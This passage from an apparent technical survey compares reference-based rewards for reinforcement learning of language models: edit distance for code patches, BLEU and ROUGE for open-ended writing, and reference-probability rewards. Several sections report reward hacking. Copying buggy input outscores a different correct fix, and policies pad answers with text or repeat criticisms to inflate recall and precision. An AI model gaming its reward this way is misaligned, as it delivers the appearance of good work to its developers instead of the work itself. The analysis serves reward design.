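A reward can also compare the meaning of an output with that of the reference. In the software stage of *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues compared a semantic score with lexical similarity, computed from the patch text as in SWE-RL. For the semantic score, they asked Kimi-Dev-72B, a language model for programming, whether the policy's patch and the reference patch were similar in meaning, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward.

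They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with each reward and measured the share of SWE-bench Verified issues it solved, averaged over four attempts. The prompt contained the files that needed fixing in one setting and four files found by an automatic search in the other. They also tested a cutoff that set the reward to 0 when the similarity was below 0.5.

| Reward | Correct files given | Files found by search |
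| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Lexical | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Lexical with cutoff | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Semantic | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Semantic with cutoff | 42.9% | 42.1% |

The semantic reward did slightly better in both settings, but the differences are small. Without the cutoff, its lead is 0.4 points when the model has the correct files and 1.1 points when it doesn't, or about two and five issues out of 500. Its advantage is a little clearer in the share of issues solved at least once in four attempts. With files found by search, that share rose from 54.4% before training to 56.4% with the semantic reward, but fell to 54.0% with the lexical one. Wang and colleagues don't report how much these figures would vary across repeated training runs.

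They conclude from the cutoff's effect that lexical scores below 0.5 are unreliable guidance. The cutoff improved results with the lexical reward by 0.2 to 0.4 points and slightly worsened them with the semantic one, so this evidence is also weak. Their explanation is still plausible. If two patches score 0.2 and 0.3, both are very different from the reference, and the gap between them may come from indentation or a common variable name. With the cutoff, both patches get 0, so the policy learns nothing from the difference.

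### Why copying the input scores well

The reward in *Nemotron-Cascade* is −1 for a patch that can't be parsed, 0 if the policy returns the original code unchanged, and the similarity score for most other patches. Wang and colleagues don't explain the rule for unchanged code, but it guards against an obvious weakness of text comparison.

Most repairs change only a small part of a file, so the broken file is already almost identical to the fixed one. Suppose a file has 10,000 characters and the reference changes 20 of them. A policy that copies the broken file unchanged is at distance 20 from the reference and earns 1 − 20/10,000, or 0.998. Another policy leaves those 20 characters alone and fixes the bug correctly by changing 60 characters elsewhere. Its distance can be as high as 80, which gives a reward of 0.992. Copying the bug therefore scores higher than fixing it in a different way,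 and GRPO would scale this gap of 0.006 up to full-sized advantages.

The same thing can happen in a single line. If the original line in the earlier example is the buggy `return a - b`, leaving it unchanged earns 0.917, more than the 0.833 earned by fixing it with `return b + a`.

Comparing patches removes most of this problem, because a patch leaves out most of the unchanged code. An empty patch shares no characters with the reference patch, so its similarity is 0. But patches usually include a few unchanged lines around each edit to show where it belongs, and these lines also count as matches. Suppose a reference patch has six unchanged lines, one removed line and one added line, each with 30 characters. If the policy removes the right line and replaces it with 30 characters of nonsense, at least 210 of the 240 characters still match, for a reward of at least 0.875.

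Some of that credit is deserved, because finding the faulty line is part of the work. But that credit leaves little of the score's range to distinguish a repair that works from one that doesn't.

### Running the tests instead

Running a project's tests measures what the program does. In the earlier example, `return a - b` fails any test in which b isn't 0, while both `return b + a` and `return sum([a, b])` pass. A policy can use a different algorithm from the reference or edit a different file and still earn the full reward. But tests check only the cases they cover, so all three programs would pass a test with b = 0.

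To use tests in training, developers need a working environment for every issue. They must restore the project as it was before the repair, install the right versions of its dependencies, and find tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code. They must also isolate each run, usually in a container such as Docker's, because the policy's code might damage the system or interfere with other runs. The trainer then runs the tests in isolation for every rollout, which is slower than comparing two strings.

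Many projects don't meet these requirements. Zhong and colleagues chose Rust projects partly because they tend to have good tests, but found suitable tests for only 2,458 of the 8,235 functions they collected (30%). Wang and colleagues write that the burden of running many containers had limited earlier work to about 10,000 different training issues. SWE-RL could use millions of pull requests because it needed only their text.

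*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends running tests whenever a repository has them and using similarity only as an additional signal. This is sound advice, because developers ultimately care whether a patch works. But Wei, Zeng, Wang and colleagues didn't train a comparable policy on test results, so their experiments don't show how much performance a developer loses by using similarity instead.

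Tests are scarce in some fields. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, trained a model to fix security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, where large datasets seldom include the means to build and run the programs. They argue that string similarity penalizes valid fixes that look different from the reference, so they averaged four comparisons. One is BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and the others compare the structure of the code:

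- the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also appear in the patch
- the share of its data-flow links, which record how values pass between variables
- the similarity of the two control-flow graphs, which record the order in which statements can run

Renaming a variable changes many characters but not the shape of the control-flow graph, so this reward should be fairer to different wordings of the same fix. Yang and colleagues report that it improved results by a relative 7.67% over BLEU alone. They measured this with CodeBLEU, which also compares code with a reference in some of the same ways. The comparison therefore favors a policy trained on those similarities, and it doesn't show that more of the patches removed the vulnerability. Their human evaluation doesn't show this either, because the experts rated how similar each patch was in meaning to the reference without running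 the patch.

### Other uses of edit distance

Edit distance is most useful when a policy almost never produces the right answer by chance. Clay and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task, producing one 68-character movie quote exactly. Their 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 0.48% of the time before training. At that rate, a group of eight rollouts would contain a success only about 4% of the time, so an exact-match reward would usually give GRPO nothing to learn from.

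The model reached 10.0% after training with a reward for exact matches only, according to the paper's results table, although the paper's text describes the run as a complete failure. It reached nearly 50% with a reward based on Levenshtein distance. The larger Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% and reached 99.9% with the exact-match reward, so partial credit wasn't necessary for a model that already succeeded occasionally.

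Partial credit was a disadvantage when the small model could already produce the quote some of the time. Clay and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on the quote first, which raised its starting rate to 14%. Exact-match training then raised the rate to 98.7%, while edit-distance training reached a lower rate. They suggest that edit distance gives the model too little incentive to prefer the exact string over a close approximation. For example, the quote in their experiment has "youre" without an apostrophe, and a policy that adds the apostrophe would still earn 0.986 under the formula above. These results suggest training with edit distance first and then switching to exact match, though Clay and colleagues did not test this.

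The task also suits edit distance unusually well because the exact text is the goal, so every edit toward it is progress. In software, an edit that brings a patch closer to the reference may fail to improve the program, or may break it.

In code completion, a model suggests the next part of an unfinished program. The suggestion is often a fragment that can't run on its own, so developers usually have to compare it with what the programmer wrote. Masud and colleagues describe a method called IRCoCo, which trains a second network to predict edit similarity and BLEU while the policy is still generating the suggestion. This gives the policy feedback on each token.

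The goal can also be to stay close to existing text. Zhong and colleagues found that language models often change more code than a task requires, especially when another model wrote the original. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td` while making an unrelated change. Asking the models for the smallest possible edit did not reliably help.

They therefore trained the Olmo model with a reward that compares its output with the original code and penalizes the number of characters and lines it changes. The model could score well on this by changing nothing, so they multiplied it by a second reward for code that builds and passes its tests. They had also removed every task in which the original code already passed all the tests, so copying the input can't earn the full reward. Training halved the size of the model's edits, and its success rate rose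 on code written by each of the other four models, but not on code it had written itself.

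## Can word overlap with a reference guide open-ended writing?

A program can score a letter or an explanation by counting the words and phrases it shares with a good example, even though there is no final answer to extract and there are no tests to run. This reward can teach a raw language model to follow instructions. But in most direct comparisons, learned reward models have trained better policies than plain word overlap, by margins that vary widely between experiments.

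### BLEU and ROUGE

Both measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation. It measures precision, the share of the rollout's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

BLEU = BP · exp( Σ w_n log p_n )

Here p_n is the n-gram precision, with n usually running from 1 to 4. With equal weights w_n of 1/4, the exponential is the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the rollout is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the rollout's length and r is the reference's. Without it, a policy could get a perfect score by writing only the few words most likely to match the reference. BLEU also counts a word at most as often as it appears in the reference, so extra repetitions of "the" don't raise the score. If there are several references, an n-gram can match any of them.

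ROUGE dates from 2004 and comes from summarisation. It measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the rollout. The ROUGE-L variant uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Suppose the reference is "The last paddlefish was seen in 2003".

| Rollout | True? | BLEU | ROUGE (single words) |
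| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The last paddlefish was seen in 2013 | No | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Nobody has sighted a paddlefish since 2003 | Yes | 0 | 0.29 |
| The last paddlefish was | Unfinished | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The false sentence has one wrong word, so its four precisions are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4. The true sentence shares only "paddlefish" and "2003" with the reference and no two-word phrase, so its BLEU score is zero. Most software adds smoothing, which makes the score small instead. Every word and phrase in the unfinished sentence matches the reference, so only the brevity penalty lowers its BLEU score. Single sentences exaggerate these errors, because two good long answers will usually share at least some names, terms and phrases.

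### Earlier attempts

Translation researchers were already tuning statistical systems to raise word-overlap scores in the early 2000s. From about 2015, researchers used reinforcement learning to train neural translation and summarisation systems directly on two of these scores, BLEU and ROUGE. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *BLEUBERI* that this earlier work had a noisy training signal and that output quality often got worse. Other studies found that the scores correlate poorly with human judgment in translation, summarisation, programming and question answering.

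*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) found that optimising a learned reward model produced better summaries than optimising ROUGE. Two years later, InstructGPT applied the same approach to general instructions, and overlap rewards played little part in training chat models after that.

### BLEUBERI

Chang and colleagues returned to BLEU because they found it agrees with human preferences better than its reputation suggests. They took about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. The data included no references, so they had strong language models write the references. They then checked how often each scorer gave the higher score to the answer the visitor chose.

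| Scorer | Agreement with visitors |
| --- | --- |
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU with five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% or 75.6% |

The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the section that reports the measurements. The second is more likely to be right, since the first would put the larger model below the smaller one, but nothing else in the paper confirms it. BLEU is either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind, and with 900 pairs each agreement rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Much of the agreement is also easy to get, since always choosing the longer answer reaches 65.1%.

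BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on maths and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look very different, a problem that symbolic checkers are meant to solve. In one example about the world's population in 2000, the language headings the user had asked for and the correct figure of 6.1 billion decided the BLEU comparison, since both were in the reference.

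Chang and colleagues assembled 50,000 prompts from the *Tülu 3* data, most of them writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Each prompt had one reference, and people had written about half of those in the larger pool. They then trained three models with GRPO, using either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, all judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

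| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The models clearly learned something from BLEU, since random rewards gave almost no gain on the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one. Training with BLEU came within 2.4 points of training with the reward model on both Qwen models and did slightly better on Llama. But BLEU lost its advantage over supervised fine-tuning on the references when both methods got the same number of training steps. Fine-tuning then beat BLEU on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two is strictly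 fair, because the methods use the data so differently.

Two of the paper's authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU and reward-model versions of Qwen2.5-7B without knowing which was which. One judged the BLEU version better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. The second author preferred the reward-model version in the remaining 47.5%, which may be more often than they preferred the BLEU version, since the 52.5% includes ties.

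More surprisingly, the BLEU version scored higher on factual accuracy than the reward-model version. An automatic checker extracted the claims from each response and searched the web for support. On three sets of questions, it found support for 64%, 85% and 49% of the BLEU version's claims, compared with 56%, 82% and 45% for the reward-model version. The checker doesn't test whether a response answers the question. When asked for the oldest living person, the BLEU version named Kane Tanaka and stated that she was alive in October 2023, although she had died the year before. The other versions made the same mistake. Still, these results are evidence against the worry that a policy trained on BLEU will learn to produce matching phrases whether or not they are true.

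Training with a single reference could also make creative writing more uniform. On the creative tasks in WildBench, one of the four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 when trained with BLEU and 67.2 when trained with a reward model. The BLEU-trained version scored 3.1 points lower than the reward-model version for the smaller Qwen model and 3.1 points higher for Llama.

### RLVRR

BLEU gives a common phrase as much weight as an essential fact. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose RLVRR, which compares only the important words and checks the answer's style separately.

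Before training, a language model reads each question and lists the key points that an answer should address. For each key point, it then picks out keywords of one or two words from the reference. Together the keywords make up about 15% of the reference's text. During training, a program finds these keywords in the rollout and records them in order, including repeats. With M key points, the content reward is

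r_content = (1/M) Σ LCS(K_ref, K_rollout) / max( |K_ref|, |K_rollout| )

K_ref and K_rollout are the lists of keywords found in the reference and the rollout for one key point, and LCS is the length of their longest common subsequence. RLVRR uses three references per prompt and takes the best score for each key point.

Suppose the question is why Facebook changed its name, and one key point has the keywords "Meta Platforms", "2021" and "metaverse", in that order.

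| Keywords in the rollout | LCS | Longer list | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta Platforms, 2021, metaverse | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 2021, Meta Platforms, metaverse | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| All three in order, then all three again | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Meta Platforms | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

Dividing by the length of the longer list lowers the score for repetition. The second rollout also loses points for its word order, which might be good English ("In 2021 it became Meta Platforms..."). A rollout claiming that the company rejected the name Meta Platforms in 2021 and gave up on the metaverse would get the full score, because the formula doesn't count anything between the keywords.

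For the style reward, the language model writes three to six short Python functions per reference. They check measurable features, such as whether the answer has about the right length or uses headings as the reference does. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

r_style = Σ w_n · check_n(rollout)

The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

Jiang and colleagues trained the models on 10,000 prompts with references from GPT-4o-mini. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks of open-ended tasks. Unlike the two Qwen models, the Llama model had already had instruction training.

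| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |

RLVRR beat the reward model by 2.0 to 2.5 points. On the Qwen models, most of that lead comes from IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a model follows explicit constraints. On Qwen2.5-7B, RLVRR led by 4.6 and 5.6 points on those two, but by only 0.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.4 on ArenaHard, where a language model judges overall quality. This is probably because code can count paragraphs and words more reliably than a reward model can. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that training against a reward model usually lowered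 IFEval scores, and suggests that the reward model couldn't detect whether an answer had followed an instruction such as "do not use commas".

RLVRR also worked well alongside rule-based rewards. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 5,000 maths problems with rule-based rewards and 5,000 open-ended prompts with RLVRR. The model averaged 51.9 on maths benchmarks, the same as a model trained on 10,000 maths problems alone. On open-ended tasks it averaged 30.7, compared with 22.6 for the maths-only model. Replacing RLVRR with a reward model lowered the averages to 50.4 on maths and 28.2 on open-ended tasks.

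The choice of keywords mattered less than one might expect. On Qwen2.5-3B, picking 15% of the reference's words at random, excluding common words such as "the", lowered the average from 31.1 to 27.0, still above BLEU's 23.8. Without the style checks, the average was 28.3. Training didn't make the model's answers noticeably more uniform. Five answers to the same prompt overlapped about as much as after training with a reward model.

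### Why the two papers disagree about BLEU

On Qwen2.5-7B, BLEU's average score was 1.3 points lower than the reward model's in Chang and colleagues' experiment and 5.7 points lower in Jiang and colleagues'. The averages cover different benchmarks, and Jiang and colleagues' average also combines scores on a ten-point scale with percentages. But both teams used MT-Bench and the first version of ArenaHard, with the same judging model, so their results can be compared on those two benchmarks.

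| | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 5,000 with the lowest BLEU scores | 10,000 chosen at random |
| References | *Tülu 3* data, partly human | GPT-4o-mini |
| Reward model | Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters |
| Longest answer in training | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Reward model's lead on MT-Bench (of 100) | 6.0 | 4 |
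| Reward model's lead on ArenaHard | 0.5 | 9.4 |

The two papers' results are similar on MT-Bench but differ on ArenaHard, so a different choice of benchmarks can't fully explain the disagreement. The evaluations did differ in some way, because the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.2 on ArenaHard in one paper and 8.9 in the other.

The choice of prompts is the best-supported explanation. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU on several sets of 1,000 prompts. The model scored 30.9 on ArenaHard when trained on the hardest prompts and 22.5 when trained on random ones. Training with a reward model on the hardest prompts gave 28.5. If the reward model did equally well with random prompts, which neither team tested, it would lead BLEU by 6.0 points, most of the gap that Jiang and colleagues found.

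BLEU may work well as a reward on prompts with low BLEU scores because the untrained model answers them so badly. In one example, it answered a request for headlines with Python code and some Korean text. Word overlap can easily distinguish that from an answer on the right subject. It is much less useful for choosing between two decent answers, and on the easiest prompts, training with BLEU made the model slightly worse.

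References probably matter too. When Chang and colleagues changed only who wrote the references, the four-benchmark average ranged from 34.6 to 45.3, though they didn't test references written by GPT-4o-mini. Jiang and colleagues used a stronger reward model, which ranked first on RewardBench in September 2025, while the one in the earlier paper ranked eleventh. A stronger reward model would widen its lead over BLEU, but can't explain why BLEU also did worse than supervised fine-tuning on the same 10,000 prompts. Finally, BLEU was the proposed method in one paper and a baseline in the other, and researchers usually put more work into tuning their own method.

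Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a worse result for word overlap in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. Chang also worked on *BLEUBERI*. The team used GRPO to train two small instruction-tuned Qwen models, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. With ROUGE-L as the reward, the average rating fell from 3.59 to 3.37 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 3.21 to 2.62 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a reward model, the averages rose to 3.99 and 3.79, although the team suspects that long answers inflated these ratings.

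Poor references may explain this result. They came from Reddit, web documents and an older OpenAI model, and imitating them directly hurt both models even more, leaving them near 2.6. If a reference is worse than what the policy already writes, rewarding the policy for resembling it makes the policy worse. But poor references can't explain Jiang and colleagues' result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Imitating 10,000 references raised the model's average from 40.9 to 43.1, while training with a BLEU reward lowered it to 39.4. The references therefore contained something useful that the model didn't learn through the BLEU reward.

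*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* compares the released BLEUBERI models with others trained from the same base models using a reward model. On chat and creative writing, the BLEUBERI models averaged 19.7 (Qwen) and 11.6 (Llama), while the others averaged 30.2 and 24.0. The comparison isn't controlled because the others also used different training data and wrote out a plan before each answer.

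### Raising recall by writing more

An obvious weakness of a recall-based reward is that adding text can raise it but never lower it. A rollout that contains the whole reference plus 500 irrelevant words still has a recall of 1.

In a simplified version of their method, Jiang and colleagues replaced the formula for the content reward with the percentage of keywords that appear anywhere in the rollout. The policy exploited this by writing very long answers to cover more keywords. The average for Qwen2.5-3B fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no content reward.

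The same thing can happen when the comparison is about meaning instead of words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models that compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better one. They wanted to reward sound critiques as well as correct choices, so they had another language model match the points in each critique with those in a human-written one. At first they rewarded recall, the share of the person's points that the model had also made. The model learned to write too many criticisms. Its reward rose during training, but its benchmark results got worse.

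Recall had looked like a good choice beforehand. In a test on 49 critiques the researchers had labeled by hand, their most accurate method used recall and identified sound critiques 94% of the time. The version that also counted precision reached 86% with the same judging model and the same points. The models that wrote those critiques had not been rewarded for padding, so the test couldn't show what would happen when they were.

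They switched to the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a person made 3 points and the model makes 30 that include all of them, recall is 1, precision is 0.1 and F1 is 0.18. Scoring by F1 removed the incentive to list everything, but in longer runs the model raised its score by repeating identical criticisms. Repetition can raise precision if the matching model counts every copy as a new match. Suppose two of the model's three points are correct, so precision is 0.67. If it repeats one of the correct points nine more times, 11 of its 12 points match and precision rises to 0.92. Wang and colleagues then told the matching model to check for repeated arguments first. BLEU's rule about repeated words and RLVRR's division by the longer list also guard against repetition.

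## Can the probability of the reference serve as the reward?

A trainer can score a policy's reasoning by how probable the reference is after that reasoning. On questions with short answers, this trains policies about as well as checking their answers does. On long answers, the versions that learn anything have mostly only matched supervised fine-tuning, and the policy almost stops reasoning during training.

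### Putting the reference in place of the answer

Suppose the question is which objects' distances can be found with the period-luminosity relation, and the reference is "cepheid variable stars". The policy writes its reasoning and an answer. The trainer keeps the reasoning, replaces the answer with the reference, and runs the policy once over the combined text. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, this pass gives the probability of each reference token. Those tokens are more probable after reasoning that arrives at Cepheids than after reasoning that arrives at supernovae.

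The method doesn't need a second model or rules for deciding whether two answers are equivalent. The extra pass takes little compute because the policy processes the whole reference at once instead of generating it token by token.

The policy's text and the reference answer must be joined carefully, because the same characters can form different tokens depending on what follows them. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cuts the policy's text just before the last character of the opening answer tag, where no token can span the boundary. Training became unstable when the cut came after the whole tag.

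### Three ways to turn probabilities into a reward

Let x be the question, z the reasoning, and y* a reference of n tokens, where p_t is the probability of token t given everything before it. The main rewards are:

- VeriFree: r = P(y* | x, z) = p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n
- RLPR: r = clip( (1/n) Σ p_t − b, 0, 1 ), where b is the same mean without any reasoning
- Log-probability: r = log P(y* | x, z) = Σ log p_t

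Zhou and colleagues propose VeriFree, which uses as its reward the exact probability that the policy would write the reference after a given piece of reasoning. If only one string counts as correct, this probability equals the average reward from sampling an answer and checking it, and using it directly is less noisy. For example, if some reasoning leads the policy to the reference 30% of the time, VeriFree gives a reward of 0.3 every time, while checking one sampled answer gives 1 or 0, with an average of 0.3 and a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

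The same argument covers the parameter update. For given reasoning, VeriFree's update is the average of the updates that sampled answers would produce, so

variance with sampled answers = variance with VeriFree + average variance due to sampling the answer

The last term can't be negative, so VeriFree's estimate never has more variance than the estimate from sampling and checking. The proof requires that only one string be correct. If a checker would also accept "Cepheid variables", the probability of the reference is lower than the probability of being right, and the two rewards no longer have the same average.

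The product shrinks quickly as references get longer, and one improbable token can ruin it. Take a reference of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, and then let one of them fall to 0.01:

| Reward | All tokens at 0.9 | One token at 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product (VeriFree) | 0.12 | 0.0014 |
| Mean (RLPR, before subtracting b) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Log-probability | −2.1 | −6.6 |

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean token probability because the improbable token may only be a synonym for the word the policy would have used. But that token may also be the one name or number that makes the answer right, and then a drop of 0.04 in the mean is easily masked by small differences in the other tokens' probabilities.

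Yu and colleagues subtract the baseline b because some references are easy to guess from the question alone, and the reasoning deserves no credit for that. Subtracting the same b from every rollout changes nothing by itself, because GRPO already subtracts the group's average reward. Clipping negative rewards to 0 does make a difference. If b is 0.5 and four rollouts have means of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the rewards become 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The policy no longer learns to prefer one piece of reasoning over another when both made the reference less probable than it was without reasoning. Without this step, accuracy fell by 2.7 points on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and by 2.4 on Minerva, a set of maths problems.

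Log-probability still differs clearly between very small probabilities of the reference, since halving the probability lowers it by 0.69 whether the probability starts at 0.5 or at one in a million. Language models' original training on text also works by raising log-probability.

### VeriFree and RLPR on short answers

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. They compared VeriFree with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained to judge whether an answer matches the reference. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter policy improved from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the verifier. At 1.7 billion parameters, both methods reached about 47%. In maths, the larger policy scored 7 points higher with VeriFree than with the verifier on the 2024 AIME, but 8.5 points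 lower on Minerva.

Yu and colleagues used RLPR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics, with no limit on the length of references. They dropped questions whose rollouts got nearly equal rewards, which keeps GRPO from scaling up tiny differences. The average over seven benchmarks rose from 40.9 to 53.6, compared with 52.6 for a rule-based verifier and 49.4 for their own run of VeriFree. On a Llama model, RLPR scored 3.8 points higher than the rule-based verifier, but they didn't filter questions this way in that rule-based run.

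Using the mean appeared to matter a great deal. When Yu and colleagues replaced it with a likelihood based on the product, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva, below the untrained model on both. (Their formula takes the n-th root of the product, although their discussion describes the plain product.) VeriFree scored 47.6% on TheoremQA and 49.0% on Minerva in the same paper, well above the untrained model, so the drop doesn't mean that VeriFree fails on the data it was designed for. Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on data that included longer references, and it still did slightly better than a comparable model trained with a verifier.

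### A direct comparison

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards under the same conditions. They trained two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters, using a method similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their version of the mean had no baseline. For questions with short answers, they used MATH and DeepScaleR with 32 rollouts per question. The table shows accuracy when the trained model always picks its most probable next token.

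| | Before | Exact match | Product | Mean | Log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, MATH | 17.1% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2% | 55.9% | 56.5% | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1% | 28.6% | 31.8% | 30.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0% | 38.3% | 38.7% | 39.2% | 37.9% |

The probability rewards did slightly better than exact match in most cases, though the results come from only two runs each. Exact match is a crude checker, and a symbolic checker might have done as well as the probability rewards. The product and the mean performed almost equally well, so RLPR's lead over VeriFree in Yu and colleagues' test may come more from the filtering, clipping or data than from the mean.

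The choice of reward mattered more when the models sampled their answers at random from their own probabilities. On MATH, the Qwen model scored 55.4% after exact-match training, 53.3% with the product and 44.2% with log-probability. The log-probability reward is very low when a policy gives the reference almost no chance, so the policy learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. Random sampling then picks the wrong ones more often. The benefit is that the policy is less often confidently wrong. Perplexity, which falls towards 1 as the model gives the reference more probability, was 1.6 after log-probability training and 8.3 after exact-match training.

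### Long answers and the loss of reasoning

For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used mathematical proofs and Alpaca, a set of general instructions. No checker was available, so they measured the perplexity of the reference. The figures for the Llama model were:

| Training | Perplexity, proofs | Reasoning tokens, proofs | Perplexity, Alpaca | Reasoning tokens, Alpaca |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
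| Before | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
| Product | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Mean | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |

Rewarding the product of the reference's token probabilities taught the policy nothing about proofs, because every reward was practically zero. Even at 0.9 per token, a 200-token reference has a probability below one in a billion. Rewarding the mean token probability or the log-probability matched supervised fine-tuning, but the policy nearly stopped reasoning. These policies had in effect learned to imitate the references, and perplexity doesn't measure whether the proofs they write are any better. The counts of reasoning tokens include formatting, and the 5 tokens for fine-tuning contain no reasoning.

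Reasoning shrank partly because, even before training, the models assigned the reference a higher probability after shorter reasoning on a given question, so the log-probability reward favored brevity. On short-answer maths problems, reasoning also shrank early in log-probability training, but then it recovered. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that useful long reasoning may take longer to learn, or that a model writing a long answer can do the necessary work internally as it writes. They do not describe either explanation as complete.

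Zhou and colleagues blame the update itself. With ∇ standing for the change in parameters that most increases what follows it, the two rewards lead to these updates for one rollout:

- VeriFree: P(y* | x, z) · [ ∇ log P(z | x) + ∇ log P(y* | x, z) ]
- Log-probability: log P(y* | x, z) · ∇ log P(z | x) + ∇ log P(y* | x, z)

In both, the part with P(z | x) changes the reasoning, and the part with P(y* | x, z) trains the policy to write the reference after it. VeriFree multiplies the second part by the probability of the reference, so that part has little effect after poor reasoning. Log-probability always applies the second part in full. If the reasoning concludes that 7 apples are left and the reference is 6, the policy still learns to write "6" after that reasoning, and so learns to ignore its own reasoning. JEPO, from *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), is a log-probability method that averages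 the probabilities of a group before taking the logarithm. Zhou and colleagues saw reasoning almost disappear on their short-answer data when they trained with it.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried a stronger penalty on drift and a penalty for short reasoning. Both preserved the reasoning but made the reference less probable. Before reinforcement learning, they also trained a model to write references after its own reasoning. Its reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but its results only matched fine-tuning. They note that JEPO eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers in its developers' experiments, with about ten times as much training.

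### GeneralThinker

All these rewards give one number to a whole piece of reasoning, so a wrong step in a successful rollout gets the same credit as the right ones. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, use the log-probability reward but vary the credit from token to token. They add the reference to the prompt and measure how much more probable each reasoning token becomes than it was for the starting model without the reference. After standardizing and limiting these differences, they obtain a weight w_t between −1 and 1 for each token and set

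A_t = A + 0.1 · |A| · w_t

where A is the rollout's ordinary advantage. Tokens that fit the reference better get slightly more credit, but no token's advantage can change sign.

On seven maths and science benchmarks, log-probability and exact-match rewards both averaged 31.5%, and GeneralThinker averaged 34.0%. More than half of that gain comes from AMC 2023, where the score rose from 20% to 30%, or four more problems. On four general benchmarks, exact match averaged 34.6%, log-probability 36.4% and GeneralThinker 37.0%, so most of the improvement over exact match came from the log-probability reward. Unrestricted weights destabilized training and lowered the general average to 34.3%. Piao and Park acknowledge that their weights may favor tokens that merely give away the answer or share its wording and format.

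### Sensitivity to wording

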